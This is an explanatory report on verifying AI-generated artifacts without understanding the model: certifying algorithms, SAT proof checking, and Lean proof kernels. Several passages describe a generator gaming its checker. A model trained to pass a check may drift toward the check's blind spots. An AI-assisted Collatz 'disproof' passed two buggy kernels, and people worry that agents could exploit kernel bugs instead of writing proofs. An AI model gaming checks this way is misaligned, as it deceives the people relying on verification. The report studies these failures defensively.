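# Checking What an AI Produced Versus Understanding the AI That Produced It

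## Outputs, generators and checkers: the terms of the question

A large language model is a neural network, trained on a very large body of text, that writes its answers one fragment at a time. Training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, which determine what it writes. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but nobody can yet fully explain from them why a request led to one answer and not another. The model is opaque in that sense, but what it writes need not be, because people have long had methods, some of them automated, for examining a computer program, a plan, a mathematical proof or a precise statement of a goal, whoever or whatever wrote it.

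In this report, an artifact is a finished output that someone can inspect apart from its maker. The generator is the system that produced it, usually a language model or an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools). The checker is the program, set of tests, person or other model that accepts or rejects the artifact. A user can know that an artifact is good without knowing how its generator works, and vice versa.

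### A request, a goal and a plan

Video game testing is a small and fairly complete example. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, look at a set-up in which a tester types what should happen in the game and software works out how to bring it about. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for giving problems to planning software. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file sets out the rules, including the kinds of object that exist, the facts that can hold, and the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file describes one task, with its objects, starting facts and goal. For a game, a planning expert writes the domain file once and revises it when the rules change,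 and software reads the starting facts from the game, so only the goal is new for every test.

The tester supplies the goal as a line of ordinary English, such as "as player 1 reach research level 4". A program pastes the line into a fixed prompt, together with the domain file and a list of the objects in the game. The prompt instructs the model to return the goal in PDDL and nothing else, with no explanation and no comments. If the request has no faithful translation, the model should return two or three sentences on why not. A typical answer looks like this one, which the prompt itself contains as a specimen:

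`(:goal (and (made p1 pulse_tank_type) (<= 1000 (resources p1))))`

It means that player 1 has made a pulse tank and holds at least 1,000 units of resources. From this point on no language model takes part. A planner, which is an ordinary search program, parses the goal and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. If the goal mentions an object that the problem file does not declare, or misuses a predicate, the planner fails visibly. If it finds a plan, a separate validator, such as the VAL tool named in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), can replay it to test whether it is executable and valid. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines a plan as executable if the preconditions of each action hold when its turn comes, and as valid if the last state also satisfies the goal. A valid plan can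 then run in the game as a test.

Anyone with ten minutes' instruction can read the goal clause above, but it doesn't show why the model wrote `pulse_tank_type` and not some other unit. That choice happened in the network, and the prompt forbids the model to comment. The model may not even produce the same result again. Balyo and colleagues point out that runs of the same model can diverge at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, largely because of numerical effects that depend on how many requests the provider's hardware processes together. Server traffic that no user sees may therefore be part of the reason the model wrote a particular clause.

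### What it takes for an acceptance to mean something

To see what a check involves, suppose a model writes a program that sorts lists of numbers. The specification is the set of requirements the program must satisfy. For every input list, the output must contain the same numbers, each as many times as before, and they must be in ascending order. Both requirements are necessary, since a program that always returns an empty list would meet the second but not the first.

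One possible checker runs the program on a thousand test lists. It checks that no number in each result is smaller than the one before it, and that the result has as many entries as the original list. This will catch most ordinary mistakes, but it will miss a program that sorts lists of up to a million entries correctly and drops the last entry from longer ones, unless a test list is that long.

A checker is sound if it never accepts an artifact that violates the specification. The thousand tests are unsound because an incorrect program can pass them all. A checker is complete if it never rejects an artifact that meets the specification. The tests are complete as long as the machine has time to finish, since a correct program passes all of them. A checker that rejects every program is sound but useless. No automatic checker can be both sound and complete for programs in general, because by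 Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it sorts. A sound checker will therefore fail to accept some correct programs. Help from the generator, such as a proof supplied with the code, makes such a checker usable in practice.

Checking one sorted list is much easier than checking the program that sorted it. Here a short checker can be sound and complete at once. The sorting program can make the job easier still by handing over, next to the sorted list, the position that each number had in the original; the checker then confirms that every position occurs exactly once and that the numbers match. Extra data of this kind is a certificate, or witness. *GraphTrials* (2024), summarising work by McConnell and colleagues on algorithms that certify their own answers, puts the requirement in one line. For an input x,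 an answer y and a witness w, the check W must satisfy:

f(x) = y if and only if W(x, y, w) = true

The right-to-left direction is soundness, meaning that any answer that passes the check is the correct one. The left-to-right direction is completeness, meaning that the correct answer passes the check if a suitable witness accompanies it.

An acceptance also depends on things that nobody checked on that occasion. These form the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the acceptance to mean what it should. For the sorted list, it includes the checker's code, the machine that runs it and the wording of the specification, but not the program that did the sorting. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) applies the same separation to a heavy computation that few people could audit, a search for the fewest compare-and-swap steps a fixed sorting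 circuit needs. It treats the search program as an "untrusted oracle". The search produces a certificate, which a much simpler, formally verified program confirms.

A checker can contain errors, so *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) verifies the checkers too. This is realistic because they are small; the one in its example fits on a page. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay about the proof-checking software Lean, applies the same design to language models. A kernel of a few thousand lines checks every step of every proof, so the AI does not need to be trusted.

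The game-testing pipeline gives a weaker guarantee. Its validator can establish that a plan reaches the goal as written, and the language model is outside the trusted base for that claim. But the tester wants to know whether the plan fulfils the request. The model is inside the trusted base for that claim because it wrote the goal that the validator checks the plan against, so the validator cannot catch a mistranslated request.

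Balyo and colleagues gave six models, all from around the middle of 2025, 90 requests each, half of which had no faithful translation into PDDL. The models were right on 92 to 96% of them. Only one of the 540 answers contained invalid syntax, so a parser would have caught almost none of the errors. In 18 answers, a model supplied a formal goal for a request that had none. One such request was for an army of five tanks, where the word "tank" was deliberately ambiguous. If a model picks one kind of tank anyway, its goal will parse and may well lead to a valid plan for a test the requester didn't want.

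### Three achievements that come apart

Three things can each happen without the other two: an artifact passes a checker, someone understands the artifact, and someone understands the generator. Understanding the artifact means being able to say what it does and how. Understanding the generator means being able to say what in the system led to this artifact and what the system would produce in other circumstances.

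StrongDM, a company that makes access-management and security software, is an example of acceptance on its own. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes how StrongDM's AI team has coding agents write, test and ship production software. People design the specifications, curate the test scenarios and watch the scores, but nobody writes or reviews the code. The models behind it are as opaque as any others.

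An example in Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* shows that a person can understand an output without understanding the model that produced it. Meijer proposes that a model write its whole workflow in a structured format, which ordinary software verifies before anything runs. In the example, a user asks for `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` to be deleted, and the model writes a workflow whose single step deletes `*.txt`, meaning every text file. Anyone who knows the notation can see what this would do. A checker whose specification protects all other files rejects the workflow, while one whose specification only requires the two files to be gone accepts it. Meijer can only guess that the model wrote it because one sweeping deletion looked more efficient than two separate ones.

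The remaining case needs a simpler generator than a language model, such as a ten-line script that strings together random valid statements until it has a program of five thousand lines. A beginner can understand the script completely, including what it will do next time. No one could follow the program it produces, and that program would fail any specification worth writing down.

Scientists who use neural networks face a version of the same separation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's reliability, or how well its predictions match what happens, from an explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches the model. The paper argues that neither check tests whether the phenomenon works the way the model does. It also borrows a distinction between understanding *with* a model and understanding *of*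 a model. A programmer who learns a new technique by reading code a model wrote has gained understanding with the model, but no understanding of it.

### Three questions a user may have

A checker's acceptance shows that an output is right to the extent that the checker is sound and the specification is the intended one. Understanding the output can also show whether it is right, and can reveal something the specification left out. Neither requires knowledge of the generator. In *Generate but verify*, a post on a statistics blog, Bob Carpenter defends this position against the economist Gary Smith, who had written that people who know the answer do not need a language model and people who do not know it cannot trust one. Carpenter replies that producing a correct answer and verifying one differ greatly in difficulty. He can never remember the exact commands for plotting data, but he can tell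 whether the ones a chatbot writes are correct.

Carpenter seems right about plotting code, but how far the point extends depends on how much work checking takes. A commenter under the post objected that finding a subtle bug is usually harder than writing the code. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives cases where checking is no easier than doing the task. Checking a translation more or less requires translating the passage again, and checking a number extracted from one of a million documents requires opening that document and finding the number.

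*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a network's opacity often doesn't affect whether a scientific claim reached with its help is justified, because the network only suggested a hypothesis and the justification came from elsewhere. Opacity does matter when people treat the network's output as the finding itself.

Whether the next output will be right is a harder question, and checking the present output does not answer it. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) recounts an early definition by Blum and Kannan in which a program checker, given a program and one input, either certifies that the program is correct on that input or declares it buggy. The certificate covers only that input. Understanding the generator would answer the question properly, because it would show where the generator fails. Without that understanding, a user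 can check the next output too, or rely on a track record, such as the 92 to 96% above, which is good evidence about similar requests but weak evidence about unusual ones.

If a sound checker has accepted a sorting program as correct for all inputs, the program will sort the next list correctly. That result doesn't guarantee that the next program the model writes will be correct.

The question of why a model produced an output is about the generator, and only understanding the generator answers it. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, tries to get that understanding directly. Text that the model attaches to its output is a poor substitute. In Meijer's example, a workflow step is described as deleting `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, but the instruction right beside the description deletes everything. A reader can catch that error by comparing the description with the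 instruction. There is little reason to trust a model's description of its own network, which a reader can't check that way.

When people wrote nearly all software by hand, a program's author could usually answer all three questions, at least roughly. This is becoming less common as AI writes more code. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution or state how much of the code reaches production without human changes, and that the figure comes from internal records which no third party has verified. Anthropic also has a commercial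 interest in the figure because it sells Claude.

According to the same filing, the code contributed per engineer per day is more than 45 times the 2024 average, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work. If they read all of it line by line, each would be reading about 45 times as much new code as in 2024. Even with a generous discount, that volume is hard to reconcile with careful reading, so most of the checking must be done by other kinds of checkers.

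## When a check makes the generator irrelevant

Three rates determine how reliable an acceptance from one of these automated checkers is. The defect rate *d* is the share of the generator's artifacts that are bad, meaning they violate the specification. The miss rate *m* is the share of bad artifacts that the checker accepts, and the false-rejection rate *r* is the share of good artifacts that it rejects.

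An acceptance can come about in two ways. Either the generator produced a bad artifact and the checker missed the fault, which happens with probability dm, or the generator produced a good artifact and the checker let it through, which happens with probability (1 − d)(1 − r). The chance that an accepted artifact is bad is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

P(bad, given accepted) = dm / (dm + (1 − d)(1 − r))

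In the sorting example, suppose that a tenth of the programs a model writes are wrong, the tests miss one wrong program in twenty, and one correct program in ten fails because the machine runs out of time. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 are wrong and 5 of those pass, while 900 are correct and 810 of those pass. So 5 of the 815 accepted programs are wrong, or about 0.6%. The table repeats this calculation for other values, always with 1,000 programs and r = 0.1.

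| Defect rate d | Miss rate m | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Chance that an accepted program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 810 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 45 | 90 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 80 | 810 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0% |

The first and second rows differ only in the model. Tests that were adequate for a good model leave the user of a poor one with a wrong program one time in three. The tests in the third row are so weak that they lower the chance of a wrong program only from 10% to 9%.

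In the last row, m is zero, so dm is zero whatever d is, and every accepted program is correct even though the model gets nine out of ten wrong. A worse generator only adds computing time. Here, 90 of the 1,000 attempts lead to an accepted program, so the user needs about eleven attempts for each one. With d at 0.999, the user would need about 1,100.

A small miss rate can be much worse than zero. Suppose the task is beyond the model, so every attempt is wrong. The formula then gives 100% for any m above zero, because only wrong programs can pass. If m is 0.05 and each wrong attempt has an independent chance of passing, a user who keeps asking until something passes has a 92% chance of accepting a wrong program within fifty attempts. If m is zero, the user never accepts a program, but at least learns that the task is too hard for the model.

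### How the generator gets back in

The defect rate is a property of the generator, while the miss rate depends on both the checker and the kinds of fault in the output it checks.

Suppose two models each get a tenth of their sorting programs wrong, and we check both with the same thousand test lists. Of the first model's wrong programs, 95% fail on ordinary lists and 5% fail only on lists of more than a million entries. For the second model, the shares are 20% and 80%. None of the test lists is that long, so the tests catch every program that fails on ordinary lists and miss the rest. The miss rate is therefore 0.05 for the first model and 0.8 for the second (the first and third rows of the table).

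More generally, if s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of a generator's bad artifacts that have each kind of fault, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the rates at which the checker misses each kind, then

m = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + …

The generator determines the shares, and the checker determines the individual miss rates. The generator therefore affects the result only through d and through the shares, which measure how well its errors match the checker's blind spots. A sound checker has a miss rate of zero for every kind of fault, so neither d nor the shares affect the result.

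For any other checker, knowing about the generator helps. Someone who knew that the second model goes wrong on very long lists could add one such list to the tests and catch nearly all of its errors. A miss rate measured on one model's errors, as people have done for human and machine reviewers, may not hold for the next model. Training that rewards a model for passing a particular check can shift its errors towards those the check misses.

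For the same reason, a second checker helps less than expected. Two checkers that each miss 5% of wrong programs would together miss 0.25% if their misses were unrelated. If both miss the same programs because they overlook long lists, together they would still miss 5%.

### Answers that carry their own proof

For some problems, ordinary software can catch every wrong answer if the generator supplies more than the answer itself. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) survey algorithms that supply a certificate with each answer, and they count more than a hundred. Their first example tests whether a graph is bipartite. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and it is bipartite if you can colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one.

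A conventional program that tests whether a graph is bipartite answers only yes or no, so the user can't tell whether it made a mistake. A certifying program adds a certificate to its answer. If the answer is yes, the certificate is a colouring of the points in two colours, and the checker looks at each line once to see that its two ends differ. If the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle, meaning a closed loop with an odd number of lines. For example, if five points A, B, C, D and E form a ring and A is red, then B must be green, C red, D green and E red, but a line also joins E to A, which is red too. Starting with green only swaps the colours. No graph that contains an odd cycle can be bipartite. The checker confirms that the lines exist in the graph, form a closed loop and are odd in number.

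Finding a certificate takes slightly more work. The program colours one point red, gives its neighbours the other colour, colours their neighbours red, and carries on until it has coloured every point. If both ends of a line are then the same colour, the program traces each end back to the starting point. The two routes, minus any stretch they share, form an odd cycle together with that line. The user only needs to see that an odd cycle rules out a colouring. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the cycle, or that every graph that isn't bipartite contains one, although the program could not always produce a certificate if that were false.

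McConnell and colleagues point out that a company can keep the source code of a certifying program secret and users can still trust its answers, since they only have to inspect the checker. They also note that if someone tampers with the program and an answer still passes, the answer is correct and the user has no reason to care about the tampering. Both points apply directly to an opaque generator.

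For McConnell and colleagues, something that accompanies an answer is a certificate only if it is easy to check and there is a simple proof that a valid certificate implies a correct answer. A complete log of the program's run meets the first requirement, because a machine can replay it. It fails the second, because the log proves the answer correct only if the program is correct, which was the original question. A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes on the way to an answer, often falls further short than the log, because it may contain nothing a machine can replay.

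McConnell and colleagues came to this view through a bug. Since 1991, LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, had included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers a graph that the test had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The developers took some days to find the mistake. McConnell and colleagues think users had believed the program's answers partly because the algorithm behind it was well known to be correct, but this fact about the generator did not rule out a mistake in the program.

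To fix this, the developers made the program justify both answers. The planarity module has 900 lines of code, and the two programs that check its certificates total 130 lines. Another module has 280 lines of code and 26 lines of checking code.

### Proving that something is the best, or doesn't exist

That second module finds the largest possible matching in a graph, meaning the largest set of lines in which no two share a point. This is like putting people into pairs when not everyone is willing to work with everyone else. In an example from McConnell and colleagues, the program finds five pairs among twelve people, with two left over. It's easy to check that the five pairs are permissible, but that doesn't show whether six pairs are possible.

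The program answers by giving each person a number, in this case 1 for four people, 2 for three people and 0 for the remaining five. The checker confirms that every willing pair either includes someone with a 1 or consists of two people with a 2. Any arrangement can then have at most four pairs that include a 1, because each uses up one of the four 1s, and at most one pair of 2s, because there are only three 2s. So no arrangement can have more than five pairs. A reader can follow this argument without knowing the harder proof that a suitable numbering always exists.

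A claim that something is the best possible is also a claim that nothing better exists, which is generally harder to certify than a claim that a solution exists. As the blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* asks, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" One can show that a solution exists by producing it, but showing that there is none requires ruling out every candidate.

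Some problems have a certificate, which is a shortcut for checking the answer. For example, the equations x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 3 have no common solution, and the certificate is to double the first equation and subtract it from the second, which leaves 0 = 1. McConnell and colleagues show that every unsolvable system of linear equations has such a certificate, and that the usual method for solving linear systems can produce it.

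For other problems, such as satisfiability (SAT), the only known certificates can be very long. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, each offering alternatives, and a solver looks for an assignment of true or false to the variables that makes at least one alternative in every clause true. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in hardware and software, writing the clauses so that a solution would describe a fault. If the solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by plugging it in. A result of "unsatisfiable" amounts to a claim that there is no fault, but it gives the user nothing to inspect, as Philipp (2026) observes of security analyses in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.

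### An unsatisfiability proof in two lines

Philipp works through a very small example, with these four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause excludes a different one of the four ways to assign true or false to x and y, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses. Trying every assignment confirms this, but a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a solver has to use deduction to show that none works.

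It can write its argument in a format called LRAT, from Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*. The format writes variables as numbers and negation as a minus sign, and a 0 ends each list. With x as 1 and y as 2, the whole proof is

`5 1 0 1 2 0`
`6 0 5 3 4 0`

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only 1, so it requires x to be true. The numbers after the first 0 are hints that list the clauses used to prove clause 5. The checker assumes x is false and takes the hints in order. Clause 1 requires x or y, so y must be true. Clause 2 requires x or not y, but both are now false. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts clause 5.

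The second line adds clause 6, which is empty. No assignment can satisfy an empty clause, so if it follows from the other clauses, no assignment satisfies all of them. The hints are clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 requires one of them to be false. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts the line and the proof is complete.

Suppose the first line were `5 2 0 1 2 0`, with the same hints but y as the claim instead of x. The checker assumes that y is false, and clause 1 makes x true. Clause 2 is then satisfied, so there is no contradiction and the checker rejects the line, although the same claim would have passed with hints 1 and 3. Rejecting true claims because they are badly justified raises the false-rejection rate but does not affect the miss rate.

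If we remove clause 4, setting x and y to true satisfies the remaining three clauses, so any proof that they are unsatisfiable would be wrong. The first line of the proof still passes, correctly, but no version of the last line can pass, whoever writes it. Steps of this kind add only clauses that hold in every solution of the problem, and the empty clause holds in none. LRAT also allows a more powerful kind of step, called RAT, which can add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones. A RAT step never makes a satisfiable problem unsatisfiable, so a proof that uses RAT steps can't reach the empty clause here either.

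The hints keep the checker simple. An older format, DRAT, leaves them out, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that a checker may then have to work through thousands of clauses to confirm a single step. In their set-up, the solver writes a DRAT proof, an unverified program adds the hints, and a small checker examines the result against the original problem. They wrote one version of the checker in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks proofs written as code), and proved that for every list of clauses and every "oracle", their word for whatever supplies the proof, if the checker returns true then the clauses are unsatisfiable. "Every oracle" corresponds to the zero in the last row of the table. The theorem holds even if the solver, the program that adds the hints and the connection between them all contain errors.

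Lean's kernel follows the same design, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, notes from a lecture course at MIT.

McConnell and colleagues note that proofs of unsatisfiability can be exponentially long, and Philipp's checkers have handled LRAT proof files of up to 4.6 gigabytes. If every unsatisfiable problem had a short proof that a machine could check quickly, then NP and coNP, two classes of problems that most complexity theorists believe to be different, would be the same. So some true answers probably have no practical certificate, however good the generator or the proof format. Certificates are still useful in particular cases. McConnell and colleagues cite a round trip through 85,900 cities that a rule-of-thumb method found. Other researchers later certified it as the shortest possible by dividing all possible tours into groups and proving for each group that no tour in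 it could be shorter.

A checker also has to be correct. Philipp found defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, which Cruz-Filipe and colleagues extended to add the hints. Several solvers, including the widely used z3, sometimes wrongly reported "unsatisfiable". A checker with a defect like that isn't sound, so the generator matters again, through d and how often its errors are ones the checker misses. But a drat-trim defect need not matter in the Cruz-Filipe set-up, because a verified checker examines drat-trim's output.

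Verified checkers have weak points too, usually where they take input or report results. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and an early version of one verified checker left the final step, printing the verdict, outside the proof. Someone could have swapped two calls at the end of the program, and it would still have passed verification while printing "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover which verdict the program prints. For LRAT, he also keeps two checkers, which separate agents wrote with different tools. The checkers agreed on all 14,555 test cases, and neither accepted any of the roughly 3,200 that they should have rejected. But they are not fully independent, because the agents that wrote the second had read the theory behind the first.

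### Is checking easier than making?

All of this depends on the check taking less effort than the work. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed answer takes a fraction of a second. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* adds Sudoku and the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

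Some people go further and claim that checking is generally easier than making. Whether they are right affects how much work, including AI safety research, people can safely hand to AI systems they don't understand. Both sides have formal arguments, but these are about somewhat different tasks.

The usual formal support for the rule comes from complexity theory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then for some problems, including SAT, a solution is quick to check but no method finds one quickly in every case.

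I have no quarrel with that as far as it goes, as the saying is, but it doesn't go very far.

The argument shows that checking is easier than solving only for problems whose solutions are easy to check, because NP is defined as the class of those problems. Whether a business strategy is good is not a problem in NP, or in any other complexity class, until someone writes a formal test for a good strategy.

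The standard counterexample, where checking is harder than making, uses programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one takes a single line, but Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Multiplication gives a less exotic example. Anyone can multiply two primes, but someone who receives only the result has, as far as anyone knows, no quick way to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes without factoring it. The check is easy if the factors are supplied too.

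The counterexample shows that judging arbitrary artifacts without a certificate can be much harder than making them. But a user who wants a program that halts can accept only programs that have no loops or recursion, or that come with a proof that they halt, and reject the rest. In the formula, this rule gives m = 0 but a high r. It is unclear how much useful work can be done under such a strict rule, since quite a lot of software needs loops and much of it does not come with proofs.

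A second reply is that the counterexample compares two different tasks, writing some program that halts and proving that a given program halts. Suppose instead that both parties face the same question, and that a method G finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. One can then define a new proof system in which every proof is blank and the checker runs G, accepting if G succeeds. Checking in this system is no harder than generating a proof in the old one, so if one can choose the proof system, checking a given claim never has to be harder than proving it.

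That argument is correct but of little use to someone using a language model. Its checker repeats all the generator's work, as with the translations in the previous section that can be checked only by translating again. It also puts G inside the trusted base, which is harmless if G provably finds only correct proofs, but a language model has no such guarantee. McConnell and colleagues prove a related theorem, that every program in a broad class has a certifying version that is only slightly slower. The certificate contains a proof that the program is correct, so the theorem helps only where someone already has that proof, and they call the construction impractical.

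Many of the properties people want concern everything an artifact might do, such as a program having no security hole on any input. Anyone can see that a copy of Instagram loads and shows photographs, but they learn little from that about whether it leaks passwords. The person checking has to cover every place where a hole could be, because an attacker needs only one and can choose where to put it. Sending back whatever looks complicated doesn't help much if the attacker has hidden the flaw in code that looks simple.

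People who are more optimistic reply that a second AI system could look for flaws, since a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. This is true of most software flaws, because an input that breaks the program is itself a certificate. But the asymmetry is the same as in SAT, where a solution is easy to check but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If the second system finds no flaws, that doesn't prove there are none, even after every flaw it reported has been fixed. The search lowers m, perhaps a great deal, but not to zero. By contrast, a certificate such as an LRAT proof leaves the attacker's freedom with no effect on the guarantee, because "every oracle" includes malicious ones. How much the adversarial argument matters for a given task therefore depends on whether the property has a certificate of that kind.

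*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a common finding that language models are better at verifying outputs than at producing them. It suggests that the task format may widen the gap, because verifying usually means choosing between options such as true and false, while producing an answer means getting a whole sequence of words right. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult open-ended mathematics problems and judge the steps of their own solutions, with human annotators deciding which steps were correct. Except on a few problems, the share of steps that a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right.

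That comparison is weaker than it sounds. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on only the correct steps, so its two scores would be equal. Beating that baseline shows that a model rejects more bad steps than good ones, but it leaves the miss rate m almost undetermined. If a tenth of the steps are bad, a checker that never rejects a good step but misses 80% of the bad ones agrees with the annotators 92% of the time. The checker in the first row of the table, which misses 5% of bad steps and rejects 10% of good ones, agrees only 90.5% of the time. Yet about 8% of the steps that the higher-agreement checker accepts are bad, compared with 0.6% for the checker in the table.

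## Machine-written proofs that no person has read

A language model judging a mathematical argument misses some of the bad steps. If the argument is in a proof assistant's language, ordinary software can check every step without any mathematical skill.

### From a proof to a term that a kernel can check

Lean, the proof assistant used in most of the recent cases, treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Programmers use types to specify what kind of data something is, such as a whole number or a list of names, and compilers routinely reject a program that puts a list where a number belongs. In Lean, "3 is odd" is also a type, and any object of that type is a proof that 3 is odd, so Lean checks a proof by checking the object's type.

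A number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd therefore consists of a value for k and a proof that 3 = 2k + 1. Slides by de Moura, who created Lean, give an example with the wrong value, k = 2. Lean reports that 3 = 2 × 2 + 1 is false, and the proof fails. With k = 1, the proof would succeed.

The same slides prove that the square of any odd number is odd. A proof of an "if … then" statement is a function. This one takes a number n and a k showing that n is odd (n = 2k + 1), and returns 2k² + 2k, which shows that n² is odd because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The kernel checks the definition once, with k unspecified, and confirms that the result has the required type for every k, without running the function on 1, 3, 5 and so on. This one check covers infinitely many numbers, which testing the sorting program on a thousand lists could not do.

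People rarely write out the complete object, called the proof term. They write tactics, commands that search for a missing piece, and Lean assembles the term from what the tactics find. In the example, a tactic for arithmetic does the algebra. A language model can write tactics just as a person can. If a tactic contains an error, or the model picks a useless one, Lean produces either no term or a term of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects. The kernel receives only the finished term, so who or what found it doesn't matter. The term serves the same purpose as the SAT solver's LRAT proof.

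The trusted base still contains the kernel, the machine it runs on, the axioms the proof starts from, and the theorem's statement, including every definition it uses.

### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

Because so much depends on the kernel, the Lean project invites people to write their own kernels and submit them to a public site, where a disagreement between kernels can expose a bug that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026). In mid-2026, the main kernels besides the official one, written in C++, were nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself.

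In July 2026 two kernels wrongly accepted the same disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Ramana Kumar published the Lean "disproof", which he had produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. It had no unfinished steps, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from False, so the bug could have been used to "prove" any theorem.

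The official kernel and the old copy of nanoda both accepted the disproof because of two unrelated bugs. Lean lets people define a kind of object in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The official kernel handles such a definition by building an auxiliary one, but in some cases it lost a piece in the process and so never checked that piece's type. nanoda did check it, but the old copy had a bug in its code for taking one component out of a compound object, and failed to verify the name of the object's type. The disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and placed it where the official kernel never checked.

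nanoda's bug was already public, and a fix was out a week before Gopinathan's report. De Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

The Lean developers fixed the kernel within an hour of Gopinathan's report and later made its checks in that area stricter. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security. It found more bugs, all of which nanoda caught and the developers have since fixed. Their online checking service now runs nanoda by default, in a version they update as fixes come in.

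The previous section's warning about a second checker applies here. A mistake made by a confused author is unrelated to the bugs in either kernel, so it is very unlikely to get past both. But a generator that searches for something both kernels will accept can find an invalid proof that gets past both, even if very few exist. The number of kernels is also a poor guide to how much protection they give. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from the official code, and an independent kernel that is out of date can have a publicly known bug.

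The disproof used metaprogramming, meaning code that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions directly to the kernel. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, so some people proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura thinks this is misguided, because an attacker could also bypass the front end by writing the compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. If the kernel's soundness depends on an untrusted program working correctly, that program is part of the trusted base.

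Another response was to prove the checkers themselves correct. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) explains that several kernels had served well for years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs in them and people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof. He has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

Breitner began with a version of nanoda that used set theory to justify each step. Each Lean expression stood for a set, and whenever the checker concluded that an object had a certain type, it also had to prove that the object's set belonged to the type's set. This would have certified each run separately, but it was too slow for practical use. His later checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof, made in advance, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. He finished it just before the largest test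 so far.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2.

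Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the argument builds on one Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaces it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a passage in which Alpöge credits Claude with the idea that, for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links.

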